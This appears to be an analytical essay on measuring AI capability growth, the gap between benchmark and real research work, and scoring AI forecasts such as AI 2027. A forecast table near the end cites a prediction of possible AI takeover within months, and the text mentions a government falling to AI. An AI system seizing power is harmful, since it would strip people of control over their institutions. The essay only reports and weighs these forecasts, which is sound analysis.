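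An 80% horizon calculated this way is also very sensitive to small errors, because both groups of tasks take far longer than 16 minutes. If October's success rate on tasks of two to four hours had been 50% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes, and at 42% it would be 3 minutes. The 50% horizon would vary much less, between 1.3 and 2.8 hours. Success rates on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would give a much more precise estimate of the 80% horizon.

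**Impossible tasks.** Naam is right that some adjustment for impossible tasks is needed. METR's tasks have a known solution or a working scoring rule, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix something that can't be fixed. Naam says uncertainty about the size of the adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much. The next table repeats the calculation from OpenAI's two groups, assuming a fixed share of tasks was impossible in both months. The last column compares October's 80% horizon with Naam's benchmark estimate of almost nine hours.

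| Impossible tasks | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time | Gap in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 32-fold |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months | 20-fold |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months | 12-fold |

The gap stays large in every row, which supports Naam's claim about the level of AI capability, but his claim about slow growth is much weaker. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would have doubled about every six months, only somewhat more slowly than on METR's tests.

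Combining different kinds of work can also hide progress. Suppose half of all tasks follow METR's curve with a 50% horizon of eight hours and b = 0.86, while agents succeed at a quarter of the other half, at any task length. The overall success rate can never exceed 62.5%, so there is no 80% horizon. The overall 50% horizon is 2.2 hours. If agents then double their horizon on the first half, the overall 50% horizon also doubles, but there is still no 80% horizon.

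An 80% horizon for mixed tasks is the right number for a manager who has to delegate every task without looking at it. It is less informative for researchers, who can learn which tasks to keep for themselves.

The two sets of task lengths may also refer to different kinds of workers. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who knows the company's code, this difference alone would cut a 33-fold gap to between 1.8- and 6.6-fold. Also allowing for a fifth of the tasks being impossible could eliminate the gap, but only if both corrections are near the top of their ranges.

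A simpler comparison is how many months real work lags behind the tests. The best models passed a 50% horizon of 51 minutes on METR's tests in early 2025 and 2.2 hours around the middle of that year. OpenAI's agents reached 51 minutes on real research in March 2026, about 13 months after the tests, and 2.2 hours in October 2026, 14 to 16 months after. At 80% success, a similar comparison gives lags of about 13 and 17 months. The lag has probably grown, as Naam says, but growth of a few months is much less dramatic than a 33-fold gap.

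### What a 46% success rate is worth

Neither 50% nor 80% is a natural threshold for usefulness. Suppose a researcher would need T hours to do a task by hand, an agent succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt leaves nothing useful. If explaining the task and checking the result take c hours, delegating saves

pT − c

hours on average. For a three-hour task with half an hour of explaining and checking, the saving was 11 minutes at March's success rate and 53 minutes at October's. The success rate doubled, but the time saved grew nearly fivefold. Marcus is right that 50% isn't reliable, but reliability matters most where checking is expensive or an unnoticed failure does damage.

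OpenAI also surveyed 101 members of its research staff about what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people gets as much done as a full team without agents, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The answer about computing power implies about 1.4 times, if labour and computing power matter equally.

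These uplifts are far below the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in October. The lower estimates come from hypothetical questions, but asking people about giving up colleagues probably makes them think harder than asking how productive they feel.

The answers fit Naam's September estimate quite well. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the self-improvement loop sustains itself if each index point raises research effort by about 15%. A loop 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself would add 1.5% to 3% per point, or 27% to 60% over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. A labour uplift of 1.4 to 1.7 raises total research effort by about 20% to 30%, near the bottom of that range. An increase of that size is hard to reconcile with METR's view that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, unless Anthropic's unreleased models help much more or OpenAI's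 staff underestimate how much their agents help.

In another poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). So the agents are valuable even though they fail at more than half of the tasks that take a person several hours.

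### Work that nobody has defined yet

Even OpenAI's data cover only tasks that a researcher has already chosen and described. Lee points out that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

METR has started to include some of these difficulties in its tests. The update by Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended work, including the evaluation designs that METR's staff found useless. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the change and wasn't surprised by the poor results.

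OpenAI's account of where its ideas come from gives an early indication of whether AI is getting better at such work. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea, and the models helped carry out the ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of these researchers developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

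For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. Some also told OpenAI that agents lack research taste and produce sloppy work that needs close review. But one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. A change in one team between two releases is weak evidence of a trend, but a plateau would matter most in the part of research where people choose what to work on.

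### More code, but not many more users

Outside the AI companies, much of the extra coding never reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. MIT Sloan described their study in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

A simple model shows how the first two numbers can both be right. Suppose AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, but the rest of the work, such as choosing features, reviewing code and testing, takes as long as before. If coding was originally 36% of the work behind a release, the time per release falls by 23% and developers can release 30% more. Making coding infinitely fast would raise releases by only another 20%, so even a large further gain in coding ability could look like a plateau in the number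 of releases.

Downloads also depend on how much time people have for new software. That time is limited, so a new release may take users from an older one. A flat download count is therefore weak evidence of how good the models are at programming.

Company profits show a similar lag. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, reported that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This isn't surprising, because companies pay for software, training and reorganisation before they see a return. The 37% figure also wouldn't change if a company's gain grew from 1% of profit to 10%, because that company would be counted in both years.

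Lack of trust also slows adoption. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued in May that a new record on METR's tests wouldn't by itself persuade American companies to let AI work unsupervised. That caution is reasonable while agents fail often and their failures are hard to spot, so companies may be slow to adopt agents that become more capable but no easier to check.

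Inside OpenAI, activity has also grown faster than measured capability. Agents' working time per researcher grew 11-fold between May and October, to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, while OpenAI's internal capability index has risen by a fairly ordinary 16.4 points a year since August 2025. An 11-fold rise in the index would be unrealistic, but counting agent hours, lines of code or dollars spent on tokens would give a far steeper curve than measuring the models' capability.

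### Slow adoption or levelling capability?

If AI's effect on the economy levels off, capability may have stopped rising, or people may not be using what already exists. Total productivity figures don't show which. If workers use AI for 10% of their work and it saves a fifth of the time on that work, the total saving is 2%. The saving rises to 4% if AI becomes good enough to save two fifths of the time, or if its abilities stay the same and workers use it for twice as much of their work. If neither changes, the saving stays flat, and the total doesn't show whether capability or use is limiting it.

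A bottleneck elsewhere in the work, like the one in the software example, can look like either. More detailed data can separate the three.

| What to measure | Slow adoption | Bottleneck elsewhere | Levelling capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a fixed set of real tasks | keeps rising with new models | keeps rising with new models | stops rising |
| What the heaviest users gain from a new model | a lot | time on single tasks, but few more finished products | almost nothing |
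| Differences between similar companies | large, and early adopters pull ahead | small once companies use AI equally | small, as late adopters catch up |
| What people wait for | training, permission and trust | reviews, experiments, parts or customers | a better model |

The fixed set of tasks is the most useful of these measures, since it doesn't change when people delegate different work. It should include tasks that agents still fail, or it will saturate like any other benchmark. People who don't know which model did the work should judge the results and record how long they spend correcting them.

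Agent use at OpenAI looks more like slow adoption than a levelling off in capability. The median researcher used $1,500 worth of agent time a day in September and $2,400 in October, at list prices. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from about $11,000 to $23,000, so the ratio between the two grew from about 7 to almost 10. Heavy users would have little reason to double their use if the agents had stopped getting more useful to them, although people who don't pay for their own use can also waste a lot of agent time.

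The rising success rates point the same way, though the mix of tasks may have changed. They don't show acceleration, because two dates give only one doubling time. Figures for the spring of 2027 would provide a second. If success on tasks of four to eight hours passed 60% by May, the odds would have grown at least 2.8-fold in seven months, compared with 3.6-fold in the previous seven. If it were still near 35% after several new models, on the same mix of tasks, slow adoption could not explain the lack of progress, because nearly every researcher at the company already runs agents all day.

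## Scoring the forecasts made from each curve

On tests of AI capability, people who expected fast growth have usually predicted results somewhat too early, while people who expected slow growth have predicted them too late by a much wider margin. Among predictions that can be checked, those that said progress would soon stall have the worst record, though many predictions of a stall give no date or measure. Outside the tests, AI revenue has beaten even optimistic forecasts, but the economic upheaval that some people predicted hasn't come.

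### What a fair score needs

The investor Nathan Benaich ends his yearly State of AI Report with forecasts for the next twelve months and grades them in public a year later. Of the 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits.

The last forecast in the October 2026 edition reads only "AGI 2027". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that this is the only one of the nine new forecasts without a definition, so it isn't clear what would make it right. A fair score needs a date, a measure and any conditions, all written down in advance. It must also count every part of a forecast that has several, as Benaich's report already does.

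A hit rate also says little unless we know how hard the questions were. One solution is to compare the forecast with a simple rule:

skill = 1 − error of the forecast / error of the simple rule

In a survey about 2025, the median forecaster expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, to reach 88%. It reached 80.9%. The best score was 55% when the survey opened, and the forecast's error was 73% smaller than the error from predicting no change, which gives it a skill of 73%. But after the survey opened, OpenAI's o3 model scored 71.7%, and against a prediction of no change from that score, the forecast's skill was only 23%.

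The natural rule for a trend is to assume that it continues at its old pace. The next table applies three curves to the 50% time horizon. The first two start from the one-hour horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and the third is Ge, Bastani and Bastani's cautionary S-curve.

| Curve | Horizon in September 2026 | Date it reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, doubling every seven months | 6 hours | spring 2028 |
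| Accelerating, first doubling in four months, each later one 10% faster | 51 hours | summer 2026 |
| Levelling off | under 10 hours | never |

The reported horizon for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours, so the accelerating curve, one version of AI 2027's forecast, did best by far. But a steady curve with the same initial doubling time of four months would have given 23 hours. Most of AI 2027's advantage over the seven-month trend therefore came from starting at the right pace rather than from assuming that the pace would increase.

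A common penalty for a probability forecast is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave it 50% loses 1 point, and one who gave it 4% loses 4.6.

### AI 2027 on its own terms

AI 2027 is unusually easy to score because it contains many dated, numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. In July 2026 they added that newer data suggested about 75%.

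The results varied a lot between measures. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The scenario also predicted that a leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

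The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The AI Futures Project got 58% to 66% by averaging over categories. The mean across the 15 separate predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. Seven of those predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. To its credit, the project chose the method that gave it the lower grade.

The time horizon's grade depends on the version of the forecast. The 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's April 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the group's published graph, which contained an error.

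AI 2027 was most wrong about how much AI would speed up AI research. A critic at Second Thoughts noted that, by the AI Futures Project's own estimate, this speed-up had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and argued that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres. The complaint is reasonable, since the whole scenario depends on the speed-up. But part of the error came from overestimating how much AI was already helping. The AI Futures Project replied that it had published AI 2027 before METR's trial showed how little AI was helping programmers in early 2025. By late 2025, AI was helping about as much as the group had thought it already was at the start.

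A pace multiplier can be converted into a date. AI 2027 has AI taking over AI research during 2027, starting 21 months after the scenario was published. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start to late 2027. At 75%, they become 28, which moves it to the summer.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) repeated the grading in August and put the pace at roughly 70–90%. It judged that the scenario's account of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", had held up very well. The mid-2026 section was less accurate, because China hadn't merged its AI projects and American companies hadn't secured themselves against major criminal groups. The biggest numerical error was in public opinion, as the public was far less concerned with AI than predicted.

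The scenario also gives values for 2026 as a whole. The last row of this table shows METR's figures for Anthropic, converted with the formula from the section on AI research, assuming that algorithms account for 40% to 80% of progress.

| Measure | AI 2027's value for 2026 | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | over $65 billion (Anthropic in July, according to Reuters) |
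| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | about $1.4 trillion (sought by OpenAI in September, according to Bloomberg) |
| 80% time horizon on tests | about 120 hours | almost 9 hours (Naam's estimate for OpenAI) |
| Speed-up of AI software research | 1.9-fold | 1.9- to 2.8-fold |

If the time horizon doubles every four months, the gap in it is about 15 months of progress. Naam thinks AI 2027 badly overestimates what AI can do in real work, but he still calls forecasters like its authors "stunningly accurate" in many cases.

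### Too fast, then too slow

The speed-up of overall progress due to AI had been the measure on which AI 2027 did worst, but in November 2026 it became the one on which reality was ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up, which is five months ahead of the scenario.

It was unlikely under their own model. They had updated their forecasts less than three months earlier, and even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%.

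The group had already revised its forecasts twice, first later and then earlier. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A major reason was that the group now expected less help from AI before that point. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, because time horizons were growing faster than expected. The group's estimate of how much AI would help had been too high in 2025, and by late 2026 the corrected estimate seemed too low.

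A model of self-improvement can err in both directions because its dates are so sensitive to how much AI helps today, which is very hard to measure. The August update includes a simple version. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If u − 1 doubles every five months, and AI can replace the programmers when u reaches 20, then

months left = 5 × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimate of u was 2, which leaves 21 months. If u is 1.2, about what METR's second trial found, the same formula gives 33 months. If u is 12, the figure Anthropic's staff reported in October for their work as a whole, it gives four months. All three starting values have had serious defenders.

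The model may also have been less wrong than it looks. About one in 25 of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance will happen, and it isn't certain that this one did. If overall progress at Anthropic sped up only 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone sped it up 1.24-fold. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found its own progress had sped up only slightly on a similar measure.

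Other forecasters were just as surprised. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz updated only slightly after METR's report, and thinks people who updated a lot should have done so months earlier, because the companies had been saying much the same about themselves.

Kokotajlo's group sharply raised its forecast. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August post noted that Kokotajlo had just lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would beat top experts at nearly all mental work by the end of 2027, from 25% to 23%. In November, the group's members put that chance at between 35% and 65%. They say METR's report was the most important reason, which is a lot of weight to give a report whose best evidence readers can't see.

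### Forecasts of slow growth

For years, expert panels have underestimated AI progress on tests. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster expected it in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance by then, and the experts 8.6%. Both groups scored badly, though the experts' 3.5 penalty points were better than the superforecasters' 5.4.

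The Institute's current panel seems to have the same problem. In 2026 the Institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasts that assumed steady growth were also too low. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Greenblatt calculated in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that if the time horizon kept doubling every 170 days, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. At that rate, the 80% horizon would have reached a little over an hour by April 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview's was about four hours. Greenblatt had said he wasn't confident in extrapolating so far and that faster growth was plausible.

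Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes another of his underestimates. He had expected time horizons to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's suite, but they seemed to be about 20 times as long.

Forecasters who expected AI very soon did much better on tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

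| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

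Even this group overestimated only one of the six, the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem. It expected 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. The revenue forecast started from an outdated figure, but tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19.2 billion.

### Predictions that AI would stall

Claims that AI will level off are often hard to score because they concern what language models can never do. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made one of the few specific ones in January 2022, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly about a year later. In September 2026, Alliancy reported that LeCun still thinks language models can't lead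 to human-level intelligence. His prediction about the table was wrong, but that doesn't refute the broader claim, which has no deadline.

François Chollet's best-known criticism has the same problem. Afifi-Sabet reports in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* that Chollet considers language models a dead end on the way to AGI and thinks OpenAI set back progress by five to ten years. Nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed without OpenAI. The ARC-AGI puzzles come closest to testing whether language models are a dead end, and models have gone from near-zero to high scores on each version. But developers have added reinforcement learning and long reasoning to the models, so Chollet could fairly answer that these are no longer the systems he criticised.

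Unlike many sceptics, Gary Marcus has attached a date to his forecast. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed a bet on whether AI would meet ten challenges by the end of 2027. They include writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. In September 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) put the number solved at "approximately zero". That count may already be too low, because one of the challenges is to turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced major results of that kind. But Marcus can still win comfortably, because several of the other challenges require literary or scientific work of the highest rank.

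Prominent optimists have also made wrong forecasts, as the same essay shows. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. In August 2026, he wrote that it would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts by August and graded four as misses, including Musk's 2024 guess and Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

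The site picks the most prominent forecasts, so its results don't show that AI forecasts in general are right only a fifth of the time. Grading forecasts as right or wrong also hides how late the predicted events came. The ledger counts Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 as a miss, but Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. The forecast was therefore perhaps a year early for Anthropic, and it may have been further off for programmers in general.

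Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as normal technology has done well so far on economic effects. Hanania's *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* argues that people who predicted rapid improvement were clearly right, which makes the lack of growth, job losses and disruption more puzzling. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those changes to take decades, so they would predict little sign of them in 2026, but so would many people with much shorter timelines.

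### Where forecasters stand now

The table lists recent forecasts and the milestone each one refers to. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

| Forecaster | Date of view | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
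| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Possible takeover by AI | Within 6 to 12 months |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
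| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | AGI | 2050, if before 2100 |

Lifland and colleagues used several simple methods to forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Many of the methods use the same recent data from Anthropic, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. One method assumes that the pace doesn't increase and still gives 2027, so the forecast depends at least as much on how close today's AI is to replacing researchers as on the shape of the curve.

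Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, spoke in a personal capacity. Mowshowitz, who summarises Christiano's talks, agrees that timelines have shortened but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of one possibility. Mother Jones calls the idea of a government falling to AI within six months an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover.

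Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also quickly brought his forecast forward. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in December 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years. He also admitted that he had chosen some of his urgent language to get governments and economists to take AI more seriously, so it is harder to treat his dates as a plain forecast.

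The Institute's median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and its median panellist gave that an 80% chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or about 40%, so the unconditional median is later than 2050.

Other forecasters haven't given a date for human-level AI. Ord predicted appreciable slowing from 2027, which nobody can score yet. The International AI Safety Report 2026 considers all three curves plausible until 2030, so almost no outcome would prove it wrong.

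The AI Futures Project's dates are also conditional, since they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies stopped training for six months in 2027 and no superhuman researcher appeared, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong. An 11-day pause like OpenAI's in September clearly shouldn't excuse a miss, but a pause of two or three months is debatable. The group could avoid a later argument by stating now how long a pause must last to count as a substantial slowdown.

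### Definitions or the curve?

Forecast dates depend on how the milestone is defined, even when the forecasters are roughly the same. The forecasts for Metaculus's two questions, which have between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters each, are four years apart, partly because the harder question also requires a robot that can assemble a model car.

Different definitions can't explain the biggest gap in the table. Lee gives the Institute's definition of AGI as AI that beats a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical tasks for no more than five times the human cost. The AI Futures Project's second milestone requires AI at least as good as the top experts at virtually all mental tasks, which is a harder standard apart from the cost limit. Yet the group gives it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the Institute's experts expect the easier one around 2050. If they used the same definition, the gap would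 probably grow. The experts answered about six months before METR's report and without assuming that nobody slows down, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than twenty years.

The curve also affects how much the definition of AGI matters. Suppose one definition requires a time horizon eight times as long as another, or three more doublings. With a steady doubling time of a year, AI would meet the two definitions three years apart. If the doubling time has fallen to one month and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the gap is less than three months. The choice of definition can therefore move the date by years for people who expect slow growth, but it matters much less for people who expect an explosion.

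Some of the disagreement is about what test scores mean for progress towards human-level AI, rather than about the scores themselves. In the survey of 421 forecasters, those who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner. Epoch AI mentions Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. He differs from Lifland mainly over how strongly benchmark gains indicate progress towards it. They could agree on every score for 2027 and still disagree about when AI will do most jobs, so only forecasts about real work can show which of them is right.

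One such forecast, Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, is almost due. Amodei has described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but argues that a more precise one with intermediate steps would have been better. The essay tries to state the prediction precisely enough that events could prove it wrong, and concludes that the prediction probably won't come true.
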